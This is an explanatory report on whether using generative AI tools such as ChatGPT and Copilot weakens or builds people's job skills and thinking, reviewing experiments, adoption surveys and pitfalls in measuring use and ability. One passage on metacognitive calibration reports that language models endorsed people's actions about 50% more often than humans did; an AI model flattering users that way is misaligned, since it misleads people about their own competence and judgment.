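# AI Use, Job Skills and Thinking Ability: What Surveys and Long-Term Studies Show

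## The question and the terms it needs

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, produce text, code or images on request. Many people now use them at work and at home, and researchers in psychology, economics and education are studying whether regular use changes what people can do on their own. Some expect skills to fade from lack of practice, while others expect people to learn from a tool that can explain things and correct mistakes.

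Suppose an analyst at an insurance company has used ChatGPT for a year to draft her monthly claims report. The reports are clearer, her manager is pleased, and she thinks she has become a better writer. But nobody has seen her write one without the tool since then. She may have learned a good deal from the drafts, and she may also have lost the ability to decide what belongs in a report. The finished reports would look the same either way.

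Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, describes an experiment by the MIT economist David Autor and six Google employees with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. A random two-thirds of the lawyers got an AI drafting assistant. After 90 days, attorneys who did not know which lawyers had used it scored the assisted drafts 0.38 standard deviations higher. (The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are; a gain of 0.38 would move a lawyer from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile.) The researchers then took the tool away and tested the lawyers' judgment. Those with seven or more years in practice had improved on average, but the juniors had not. Google ran and paid for the study, and Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that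 only 91 of the lawyers completed all of it.

### Three things a study can measure

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI tool, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without the tool. The analyst's manager sees only her assisted performance. Most surveys collect a third thing, people's opinions of their own ability.

Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, measured assisted performance, unassisted performance and people's ratings of their own success in one experiment. They recruited adults online to play the closing stages of Othello, a board game in which the player with more than 32 of the 64 discs wins. One group of 111 played a first puzzle with a chat assistant that the researchers had given the best next move, and another 100 played it alone. Everybody then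 played two similar puzzles without help. The assisted players finished the first puzzle with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for the others. On the later puzzles their lead was only a quarter of a disc, which was not distinguishable from zero. Yet they rated their own success on those later puzzles higher, at 2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale.

Individual players diverged more sharply. One opened with "where?!", sent "now?" four times, and won with 33 discs after a 68-second conversation. Alone, the same player averaged 24 discs, and their self-rating fell from 6 to 1. Another asked the assistant about general principles, lost badly with 19 discs, and then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study. Among the 97 players who finished every round, those who did better with the assistant tended to do somewhat worse without it (a correlation of −0.31, on a scale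 from −1 to +1 where 0 means no link). Ranking the players by their assisted results would have put many of them in the wrong order for unassisted performance. However, a session of Othello is very different from a year of claims reports, and the players were novices with no prior skill to lose.

Forecasts of how well people will do without AI go wrong in the same way. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could ask for AI hints. Results from the middle period overstated how well people who asked for hints would do alone afterwards, and slightly understated it for those who never asked.

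People's opinions of their own performance need particular care because they can be too high or too low. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a research institute's account of experiments with questions from the American law school admission test, reports that people did better with ChatGPT but still overestimated how well they had done. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) puts the gain at about 3 points and the overestimate at about 4. Those people were judging work they had done with the tool. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their own scores on a final test. They guessed too low on average, and access to AI made no significant difference to the size of the error.

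People can also misjudge what AI does for them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked students how much AI would raise their test scores. Students without access to it expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points, while those with access, most of whom had used it, guessed 3.0. The measured effect was 3.9.

### Offloading, deskilling and never-skilling

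In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Risko and Gilbert defined the term as using physical action to change a task so that it takes less mental effort. Their examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. People also offload mental work to notes, calculators and AI. A sales manager who has Copilot summarise forty emails before a call has offloaded the reading. We can't tell from this alone whether she will be less able to read forty emails herself tomorrow.

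What a person hands over to AI matters as much as how often they use it. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, imagines two people who each turn to AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the core argument. A count of AI use would be the same for both, although only the first is still practising how to argue. Ru also distinguishes carrying out steps from steering the work, which means setting the goal, judging the result and deciding when to stop. A person can delegate many of the steps and still do all of the steering.

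Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their work.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because a tool replaced the practice. Lenharo's example is a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers carried out a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did worst on questions about finding errors in code. One task is only a small part of anyone's training, but the result fits the term, since the AI group got through the work and knew less about it afterwards than the others. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision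 support* credits the pairing of the two terms to the physicians Berzin and Topol, who added mis-skilling, the learning of wrong habits from an AI's mistakes.

Deskilling and never-skilling call for different evidence. Showing that the analyst has lost skill requires a record of what she could do before. A trainee who never learned to structure a report has no earlier skill to lose, and his unassisted scores might stay flat or even rise slightly. His gap is visible only when he is compared with trainees who learned the work without the tool.

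Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, separate skills, which people learn through practice and use for particular tasks, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which underlie many tasks. Headlines about AI and "thinking" often miss this distinction. Cash and colleagues think handing the practice over to AI will almost certainly harm the skill. They are much less sure about basic abilities, partly because decades of brain-training research have found that people improve at the exercise and hardly at anything else. If training barely improves these abilities, a lack of practice may barely weaken them. This argument is suggestive at best. Cash and colleagues note that schooling does seem to change basic abilities a little, so the effect of years of offloading is still an open question, especially in childhood.

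The skills a person has also differ from the skills a job requires. Some writers use "deskilling" to mean a change in the job. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* quotes a definition under which clinicians have "reduced opportunities to exercise particular skills". A doctor with fewer scans to read may still read them as well as before, at least for a time. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a shift in what medicine requires, from memorised knowledge towards checking and adjusting what the software produces. Knowledge workers in a survey that Ru summarises reported a similar shift in their effort, from gathering information to verifying it and from doing tasks to overseeing them.

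An employer who reports that AI has changed the skills the firm needs is describing demand for skills, not workers' ability. The two are connected because workers get no practice in skills their jobs no longer require, and an analyst may need much the same knowledge to check a report as to write one.

### Why AI might weaken skills or build them

Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, reviewed the research up to October 2026 and proposed four mechanisms by which working with AI could change what people know and can do.

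The main reason to expect harm has been called substitution of practice. People build skills through effortful steps, and when AI does those steps, the result improves but people miss the practice. Learning researchers knew well before chatbots that conditions that improve performance during practice can impair retention. In a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, cited by Riva and colleagues, unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% and lowered later exam results by 17% compared with students who never had it. Similarly, in a logic puzzle study by Wu and colleagues, people who spent a larger share of their time working on their own before asking for help tended to gain more ability. The number of requests made little difference after the researchers controlled for that share.

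Most hopes that AI will help people learn rest on scaffolding and feedback, through which AI can support the effort of learning without replacing it. In the same school experiment, a version of the tutor that gave hints and withheld solutions largely removed the loss. Using AI for explanation also seems to help. Contractor and Reyes found that AI raised students' unaided test scores, and that the gains a week later were larger among students who had used it to explain concepts than among those who had it write for them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result because the students chose how to use AI.

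People can also build skill through feedback on their own attempts and exposure to good work. Cash and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for both, including *Coach not crutch* (Lira and colleagues, 2025), on AI output as a model to imitate. People can also put the effort they save into harder tasks, which are practice too. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning* argues that physicians who hand over data extraction can spend their attention on complicated cases and on talking to patients.

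Riva and colleagues use "metacognitive calibration" to mean how accurately people judge their own competence and the AI system's reliability. It can help or harm their skills. An analyst who wrongly believes she could still write the report alone has no reason to practise, but one who knows which parts she has stopped doing can start doing them again. An assistant that agrees too readily makes accurate judgment harder, and Riva and colleagues cite work in which language models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other humans did.

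Organizational aggregation, the last of the four, is how changes in individual workers add up across a firm. At one company, an AI assistant trained on text from the best customer-support agents spread some of their methods to newer colleagues, who improved faster. Agents kept part of their gains when the system went down, which is hard to explain unless they had learned something. But if everyone drafts with the same model, the firm may end up with fewer ways of approaching a problem.

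Riva and colleagues present the mechanisms as hypotheses. Most of the supporting studies followed individuals for minutes to weeks, and the organizational effects are largely inferred. In the short experiments, a drop in performance just after people lose access to the tool might reflect irritation or a change of routine as much as lost ability.

### What an association can mean

Claims about AI's long-term and workplace effects rest heavily on associations. Two things are associated when knowing one helps you guess the other, as with a person's height and weight. In a survey of 666 people that Riva and colleagues discuss, those who used AI more often had lower scores for critical thinking. The researcher measured everyone once and compared them with one another, which is called a cross-sectional study. Riva and colleagues point out that this design cannot establish cause. Such a pattern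 can come about in four ways.

AI use may have lowered the scores, which is the usual interpretation in headlines. Ability may instead have influenced use, if people who find hard reasoning a strain turn to AI more often. This is called reverse causation. A third factor, such as age or education, may have affected both, and is called a confounder. Or the pattern may be due to chance in who happened to answer.

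Chance becomes a serious worry when researchers test many links at once. Someone who tests twenty links that do not exist should expect about one to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Siyan and colleagues faced this problem in a first study, with the game Connect Four, where they compared several kinds of message that players sent the assistant and found that players who reasoned aloud did better afterwards. Because they had made many comparisons, they treated the result as exploratory and tested it on new players in Othello, where it appeared again. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but others remain possible. Siyan and colleagues acknowledge that players who study the board closely may be the ones who both reason aloud and learn more.

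Several of these explanations can be true at once, and their effects can cancel out. If the strongest writers in the analyst's office took up AI first and it then weakened their skills, a single round of tests taken without AI might show users and non-users scoring about the same. A reader could then wrongly conclude that AI had no effect.

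## How AI use and skill are measured

To link AI use to ability reliably, researchers need to measure who uses AI, what they use it for, and what they can do without it. Even for the simplest question, whether a worker uses AI at all, published figures for rich countries range from about a third of workers to nearly nine in ten.

### Why surveys disagree about the number of users

In Britain, 32% of workers use AI for their job, according to YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*. In the United States, 41% of the 5,875 workers surveyed in March and April 2026 by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, said they used it for work. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, put the American share in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of 2025. *Nearly 90% of Workers Are Using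 AI at Work* (Ticong, 2026) reports 89% from a poll of 1,000 employees by the online learning company Study.com.

Probably only a small part of the gap between Britain and America, if any, is real. Hartley and colleagues ran comparable surveys in other countries and found that about 40% or more of workers used generative AI in both Britain and America.

Survey estimates of AI use depend on who answers, because use varies widely between industries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports AI use by 70% of American workers in the information sector and 21% of those in hotels and restaurants. A poll that over-represents office staff will therefore overestimate use among all workers, whatever its size. The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026) reports 87%, but all 6,000 respondents were full-time "digital workers", a group that includes few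 restaurant or construction workers.

Another problem is that most online polls use panels of volunteers, who may be quicker than other people to try new software. Hartley and colleagues weighted their answers to match the workforce by age, education and race, which helps, but volunteers can still differ from other people of the same age, education and race. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* uses a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses, so people cannot opt in. This method costs more, and the sample was only 1,106 employed adults.

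Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that, among employed people who had used AI in the past week, half used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The phrase in its title, "Half of employed AI users now use it for work", is easy to misread as half of all workers.

Estimates of AI use also differ widely depending on whether they count firms or workers. In late 2025, according to Allen's note, 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that had adopted some form of AI. All three figures can be right because firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, so a few large adopters can employ most of the workforce while most small businesses don't use AI.

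A survey's results can jump when its wording changes. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that when the bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", the share saying yes rose from about 10% to 17%. Firms that used AI for marketing or accounts had reasonably been answering no to the old question.

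Respondents also have to decide what counts as AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a Pew survey in which 57% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only 33% had ever used a chatbot. The others were presumably thinking of things like recommendations and voice assistants. Respondents can also underreport their use, since specialised software may contain AI without its users knowing, as Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out. Hartley and colleagues reduced the guesswork by reading respondents a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, before asking about it.

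The share of workers counted as AI users also depends on how often they must use it to qualify. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, described in WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026), half used AI at work at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% daily. The choice of threshold does not explain the high Study.com figure, because WHO's *Nearly 90% of Workers Are Using AI at Work* (2026), which summarises the Study.com poll, gives 41% for daily use, about three times Gallup's share. The poll more likely reached an unusual set of workers.

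People may also misreport their AI use. Kale, Ling and Imas surveyed 338 university students for *Underreporting of AI use*. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*. When the researchers asked other students to explain the gap, they mostly cited shame and fear of looking incompetent. Students may also overestimate their classmates' use, so the true share could lie anywhere between the two figures. YouGov found that 11% of British workers who use AI do so with tools their employer would disapprove of or has banned, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Allen suggests that senior managers, by contrast, may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

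The share of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, but that it assisted 6.3% of all work hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, that is roughly 16% of their time. SHRM's respondents at workplaces with AI said that 46% of their work "involves AI assistance". That question measures something different, because an email that took ten minutes to write and one second to spell-check with AI still involves AI assistance. Among British AI users surveyed by YouGov, 35% used it every day, but 60% said it did "very little" of their work.

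### What people report and what the logs show

Software logs record what people did with a tool, so comparing them with people's own answers shows how far to trust those answers. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, AI use should have been easy to remember, because the session took around an hour, there was one button for AI help, and each click lost the participant points. Even so, 8 of the 150 participants (about 5%) gave answers about their AI use that contradicted the logs, and the researchers excluded them. A survey that covers the past month across several tools relies much more on memory and has no logs to check the answers against.

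People report their AI use less accurately when they have to recall a longer period. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) compared how often 731 product managers at Microsoft said they used generative AI with their Copilot logs. The rank correlation, which shows how similarly the two measures order people, was only 0.37. In a study described in PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI*, members of the public estimated their own AI use, and their estimates correlated only moderately with their browsing records.

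People's reports of their AI use may be accurate even when they don't match the logs. The product managers reported their use of all generative AI tools, but the logs covered only Microsoft 365 Copilot, so someone who worked mainly with another tool would appear to have overstated their use. The browsing study likewise missed anything outside the web browser.

Logs can miss some use of even a single product. The data in *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) come from Copilot's chat window and leave out what people do with Copilot inside a document or an inbox. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), 38% of workers randomly given a licence used Copilot in a given week, with firms ranging from 9% to 75%. A worker at a firm with low Copilot use who preferred ChatGPT on her phone would count as a non-user. A study comparing users with non-users would then put her in the wrong group and understate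 the difference between the groups.

The product a study examines also affects the kind of use it finds. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a sample of conversations from the consumer version and found that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. *AI in the Enterprise* puts the share of work-related use in Copilot's chat window at between 82% and 89%.

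### Why frequency is not enough

Surveys seem to capture how much people use AI better than what they do with it. For a master's thesis, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) surveyed 24 ChatGPT users about their habits and analysed the chat histories of another 24. The two groups roughly matched on the number and length of sessions but differed on everything more specific. Survey respondents tended to report writing paragraph-length prompts, while the logs contained many one-line prompts. The typical user's logs covered four broad types of task, compared with two in the survey. The groups were very small and consisted of different people, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

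Larger studies have had similar results. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised use by similar amounts according to ChatGPT logs (66 percentage points) and students' own reports (61 points), but students underreported drafting and editing with AI. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people said what they mainly used AI for and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most common kind of use, and participants underestimated how often they asked AI subjective personal questions. After seeing the analysis, 92% agreed that it was accurate, so they seem to have misremembered their use rather than disagreed about the categories.

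Ru's distinction between using AI to polish sentences and using it to make the argument also applies to office work. In YouGov's survey, 56% of workers who used AI had it edit or check text they had written, and 46% had it write letters or emails for them. Asking only how often people use AI would not distinguish between these uses.

In the logic puzzles, time spent working alone predicted learning better than the number of requests for help did. One more minute of solo work, out of twenty, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers on later puzzles without AI. The estimate for requests was close to zero, but its margin of error was about as large as the estimated link for solo work, so the study, with 124 people, could not rule out that the number of requests also predicts learning. People who persist longer before asking for help may also have learned faster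 anyway.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Peer Teaching in Orthopedic Clinical Education* similarly found no link between how often medical students used an AI tool and how much they knew afterwards (a correlation of −0.08). No student used it more than 20 times a week, and such a narrow range would make a real link hard to detect.

### Four ways to measure ability

Self-ratings are easy to collect and can be used for any job, but they can reflect status or confidence rather than skill. SHRM asked workers to describe their level of AI experience and also gave those who used AI an eight-question test of AI knowledge and its practical use. Directors and executives were much more likely than other staff to call themselves advanced or expert, but test scores were spread fairly evenly across job levels. The test was short and covered AI rather than the workers' own trades, but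 the self-ratings alone would have suggested that skill rises with rank.

In most research on self-assessment, the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. HIIT reports that this pattern disappeared among people using ChatGPT, who overestimated themselves regardless of how well they performed. Researchers therefore cannot use corrections from older studies to adjust people's ratings of work they did with AI.

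A supervisor's rating at least comes from someone other than the worker. Supervisors know the job and see a person's work over months, including things no test covers, such as how she deals with an angry client. But, like the analyst's manager, they mostly see work done with AI's help. Supervisors also differ in how generous they are, and a well-liked employee may get the benefit of the doubt. Most of the managers in the Microsoft study said they used AI in some way for performance reviews, for example to summarise feedback from colleagues or to check their own judgments for bias. This may make reviews fairer, or it may make them all sound alike.

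Work records, such as claims processed, errors found or hours per case, do not depend on anyone's opinion. They often go back years, so a researcher can see how someone worked before AI arrived. But they too measure performance with whatever tools the person had, and they cover what is easy to count. The Copilot experiment tracked emails, meetings and documents, but a worker who produces twice as many documents may not be better at her job. A count of finished documents would also leave out the roughly four hours a week that workers in SHRM's survey said they spent fixing AI output.

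Only a test that people take without AI measures unassisted performance directly, but even that can mislead. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the group with cheap access to AI was just as accurate on the final puzzles as the group that never had it, but took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92. A test that scored only right answers would have shown no difference. Practice can also distort the results. People who never asked for AI help improved by 90% between the first and last rounds, in correct placements per minute, because they had done more puzzles. If every AI user had improved by 40%, a before-and-after comparison would have looked like a success, even though they had improved less than people who never asked for help.

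Researchers must also make sure that people tested "without AI" are not using it. Wu and colleagues excluded 14 people for inattention because they repeatedly left the puzzle screen, but someone who leaves the screen during an online test may be asking a chatbot. A short test also covers a small part of most jobs. It may show whether the analyst can still summarise a table of claims, but not whether she would notice that the table is wrong.

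Claims about "thinking" usually rest on general tests. One of the best known is the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, in which test-takers read about 25 short descriptions of everyday situations. They respond to each in their own words, then choose or rate answers from a list. The test covers verbal reasoning, analysing arguments, testing hypotheses, judging likelihood, and making decisions. In one sample question, a magazine reports that teenagers who smoke more get lower grades and suggests that preventing smoking would improve their grades. A good answer points out that something else could explain both the smoking and the low grades.

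The written and multiple-choice halves of the test measure somewhat different things. The written half requires people to think of the objection themselves, while the multiple-choice half requires them only to recognise it in a list. Someone used to choosing among AI suggestions might do well on the multiple-choice half and poorly on the written one, so a study that uses only the multiple-choice half to save time could miss the loss of skill it was designed to detect. A high score also does not guarantee skill at a particular job, which requires knowledge of the subject too.

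### How errors shrink or inflate a correlation

Suppose that people who use AI more really do have somewhat lower ability, with a correlation of −0.30. A study will probably report a weaker one, because both measurements contain random error. People misremember how often they used AI, guess luckily on a test, or sleep badly the night before. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. The effect on the correlation follows a simple formula:

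observed r = true r × √(reliability of use × reliability of ability)

If the true correlation between AI use and ability is −0.30, and the measure of AI use has a reliability of 0.6 and the test 0.7, a study would show a correlation of about −0.19. This is −0.30 multiplied by about 0.65, the square root of 0.6 × 0.7. A researcher needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.30, but a little over 200 to detect −0.19. With only 100 people, the researcher could easily miss it and report that AI use has no link to ability. Adding participants makes the estimate more precise, but it stays centred on −0.19 unless the measurements improve.

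Based on the Microsoft comparison, a true correlation of −0.30 would shrink to about −0.11 (−0.30 × 0.37), even with a flawless test, if the Copilot logs were a perfect record and the errors in people's answers were unrelated to their ability. The logs were incomplete, so the real shrinkage is probably smaller. But if weaker workers are more embarrassed about using AI and hide it, the errors depend on ability and can push the correlation in either direction.

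Shared-method bias can create a false correlation when both measurements come from the same source, typically one person rating her AI use and her ability in a single questionnaire. Some people tend to agree with statements or choose high numbers, whatever the question. If that habit accounts for a fifth of the variation in answers to each of two questions, the answers will correlate at about +0.20 even if AI use and ability are unrelated. Adding this to the −0.19 above gives a result close to zero, which would hide a real negative link.

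The bias can also make AI look harmful. A worker who is anxious about AI may agree both that she relies on it too much and that her skills have slipped. Across many workers, such answers link reliance to decline even if nobody's skills have changed. This is one of the first explanations to consider when studies find that people who depend on AI also say it has weakened their abilities. Testing ability separately reduces the problem but leaves other explanations open. Other explanations also remain for Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people, which collected AI use and critical thinking in one questionnaire.

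Directors in SHRM's survey may be another case. They reported the most AI experience, the largest share of work done with AI and the most hours saved, but they did not stand out on the test. They may well use AI more than their staff. However, confidence could inflate all three of a person's answers, so the three together are weaker evidence than they appear.

### A checklist for reading a study's measures

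- Who answered, how did the researchers find them, and what group is the percentage a share of?
- What did respondents take "AI" to include, and over what period?
- Did anyone compare reported use with logs? If so, which tools did the logs leave out?
- Did the researchers find out what people handed over to AI, or only how often they used it?
- Did people do the ability test without AI, and how did the researchers make sure of it?
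- Does the score include speed as well as accuracy, and could practice alone explain a gain?
- How reliable is each measure, and how far would that shrink a real correlation?
- Did the same person supply both the rating of AI use and the rating of ability?

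## What workers and employers say AI does to skills

Two 2026 polls appear to conflict on whether AI helps or harms workers' skills. In a poll by the news channel CNBC and the survey-software company SurveyMonkey, 45% of workers who use AI said it had improved their critical thinking, as did 60% of those who use it daily (SurveyMonkey, 2026). In *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026), from GoTo, which sells communications and IT-support software, 39% of employees said AI was eroding their skills and making them less intelligent. Among Generation Z, the youngest workers, 46% said so.

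Both results could be accurate. Even if the same people had answered both polls, nobody would need to have given both answers, because 45% and 39% add up to less than 100%. Someone could also reasonably give both. A sales manager might believe that finding flaws in ChatGPT's arguments has improved her judgment, but that she can no longer build a spreadsheet from scratch.

Other surveys from 2026 covered workers' fears of losing skills. In the *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) from Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of medical reference works, 77% of American doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. In Henley Business School's *AI attitudes* (2026), 35% of British workers were worried about losing skills over time.

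| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyMonkey | CNBC and SurveyMonkey | Workers who use AI, third quarter of 2026 | AI has improved their critical thinking (a paraphrase) | 45%; daily users 60% |
| GoTo | GoTo, with the research firm Workplace Intelligence | 1,250 full-time knowledge workers in ten countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI is "eroding their skills and making them less intelligent" | 39%; Generation Z 46% |
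| Wolters Kluwer | Wolters Kluwer; the pollster Ipsos ran it | 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the US, March 2026 | "How concerned are you about deskilling?" | Doctors 77%; nurses 70% |
| Henley Business School | Henley Business School | 2,900 full-time workers in the UK, 2026 | Concerns about using AI at work (a paraphrase) | Dependence 42%; losing skills 35%; spotting errors 28% |

SurveyMonkey's list of findings gives no sample size, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. GoTo reports 2,500 respondents, but half were IT decision-makers, and the 39% figure is based only on the other half.

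### Worry, reported change and measured change

People who worry about losing skills are making a prediction, and people who report a change are saying what they believe has already happened. Measuring a change requires testing the same people without AI at least twice, or having records that serve the same purpose. None of the four surveys included a test.

Press accounts often overlook these differences. Lenharo described the doctors and nurses in the Wolters Kluwer survey as worried about losing their own skills, but the question referred only to "deskilling" and did not specify whose. The researchers also asked 254 patients the same question, and 68% were concerned. Patients have no clinical skills to lose, so they must have been thinking of their doctors and nurses. Many of the clinicians may likewise have been thinking of colleagues, trainees or the profession as a whole.

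A 2026 American Medical Association survey reported doctors' worries about trainees separately. According to eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 88% of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive about skill loss related to AI, and 70% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about current medical students and residents. Neither figure is a clear measure of how many doctors fear deskilling, because the first includes people with only a mild concern and the second is largely a worry about never-skilling, in which trainees fail to develop skills in the first place. In the same survey, 76% said AI improved their ability to care for patients, which is compatible with worry about skill loss because it describes their work with the tool. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that 81% of doctors use AI, up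 from 38% in 2023, so many of them had only a short experience to judge from.

News coverage can present workers' reports of change as worries. HR Dive (2026) wrote that overdependence had made workers in GoTo's survey "concerned" that their skills had weakened, but those workers had made the stronger claim that their skills were already weakening.

People may worry about losing skills they go on to keep, or lose skills without noticing. Researchers measured a skill loss among endoscopists in Poland, but nobody has tested the doctors who told Wolters Kluwer they were concerned about such losses. Worry may protect skills if it leads people to practise. In the Henley survey, 63% of workers sometimes chose not to use AI when they could have, and the school suggests fears of dependence and skill loss may be among the reasons.

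Daily users' enthusiasm is also hard to interpret. SurveyMonkey reports that 29% of workers use AI daily and another 34% use it less often. If those two groups make up its "AI users", about a third of the less frequent users said AI had improved their critical thinking, compared with 60% of daily users. More use may bring more improvement, but people who feel that AI sharpens their thinking also have a good reason to use it every day, and daily users have a reason to believe that it helps them.

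### How wording and sponsors shape the answers

GoTo's statement combines two claims, so an employee who thinks AI has weakened her spelling but not her intelligence can neither accept nor reject it accurately. GoTo dropped the milder claim in its press release, *Half of Employees Say They Rely Too Much on AI* (2026), and wrote in the headline that 39% say AI "Is Making Them Less Intelligent". The other four statements in the same chart are also unflattering, including trusting AI more than one's own judgment and having worse social skills because of AI. Respondents who tend to agree with whatever they read would raise all five percentages.

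SurveyMonkey's findings tilt the other way, giving the share of users who said their critical thinking had improved but not the share who said it had got worse. The remaining 55% may all have noticed no change, or many of them may have felt their thinking had declined. A question that offered "improved", "worsened" and "no difference" would have separated these groups.

Asking people how concerned they are about a risk encourages them to say they are concerned. Wolters Kluwer found that 74% of clinicians were concerned about deskilling, 74% about AI hallucinations (false statements that look plausible) and 72% about bias from sponsored content. Respondents who rate each risk separately can be worried about all of them. Wolters Kluwer's *AI survey insights* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which respondents had to rank eight risks, and patient safety came first by a wide margin. Separate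 ratings mostly show whether people take a risk seriously at all, so ranking is better for finding their priorities. The question format may explain part of the gap between the 77% figure for American doctors and the 35% figure for British workers, though the two groups also do very different jobs.

The seven-point gap between doctors and nurses may not reflect a real difference, because gaps of that size often arise by chance between groups of 203 and 152 people. Ipsos recruited both groups from online panels, so doctors who enjoy answering questions about technology may be over-represented.

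Commercial interests can also favor alarming findings about AI. GoTo sells AI-enabled products, and its report combines many worrying results with recommendations for clearer policies, more training and better tools. It also estimates that American businesses could gain $2.9 trillion a year by using AI fully. GoTo's research partner, Workplace Intelligence, promotes the project in its *Case Study* as a look at the problems companies face and at how GoTo is "helping lead that shift". Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a medical reference that its report lists among the trusted databases clinicians use to check AI's answers, so doctors who fear careless dependence on chatbots are likely customers.

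Sponsors can influence which questions a survey asks and which results it headlines, though none of this suggests that the companies invented their numbers. SurveyMonkey announced that workers "show no signs of overreliance" because only 6% of AI users turn to AI first for a task, while 58% try to work it out themselves before asking. Another 30% don't use AI for problem-solving, so among those who do, about 9% turn to it first. The answers also don't show how long people tried, so the 58% could include workers who gave up after ten seconds. When GoTo asked employees directly about reliance, half said they relied on AI too much.

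### Confidence, effort and critical thinking

People may answer more accurately about a task they remember than about their thinking in general. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked 319 knowledge workers, who all said they used generative AI at work at least once a week, for three real examples from their jobs. They sought one example each of AI creating something, finding or handling information, and giving advice. The 936 usable examples included a nurse's leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics and a teacher's picture about hand-washing.

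For each example, participants answered yes or no to whether they had done any critical thinking. Lee and colleagues had first shown them what might count, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

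Workers reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with roughly half the odds of reporting it (a coefficient of −0.69 on the log-odds scale). For someone who reports critical thinking for 60% of tasks, halving the odds from 1.5 to 0.75 would lower that share to about 43%.

Unlike confidence in AI, self-confidence was associated with more reported critical thinking. Each extra point of self-confidence went with about 30% higher odds of reporting it, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output with about 36% higher odds. The statistical evidence for these two links was weaker than for confidence in AI. People who generally reflect on their work also reported more critical thinking, which suggests that some of the variation comes from habits people had before they used AI.

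Lee and colleagues do not claim that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Some participants described something like this, and 83 of the 319 mentioned trusting or relying on AI as a reason for not thinking critically. But 55 said the task was too trivial to need critical thinking, and the study did not measure task difficulty. People have good reason to trust AI more and think less carefully when a task is easy. A worker who has ChatGPT tidy up a routine email may rate their confidence in it five out of five and barely reread the result, but examine every line of a contract. Difficulty could therefore create much of the association even if AI had changed nobody's habits. Participants also reported both their own confidence in AI and their own critical thinking, which risks shared-method bias.

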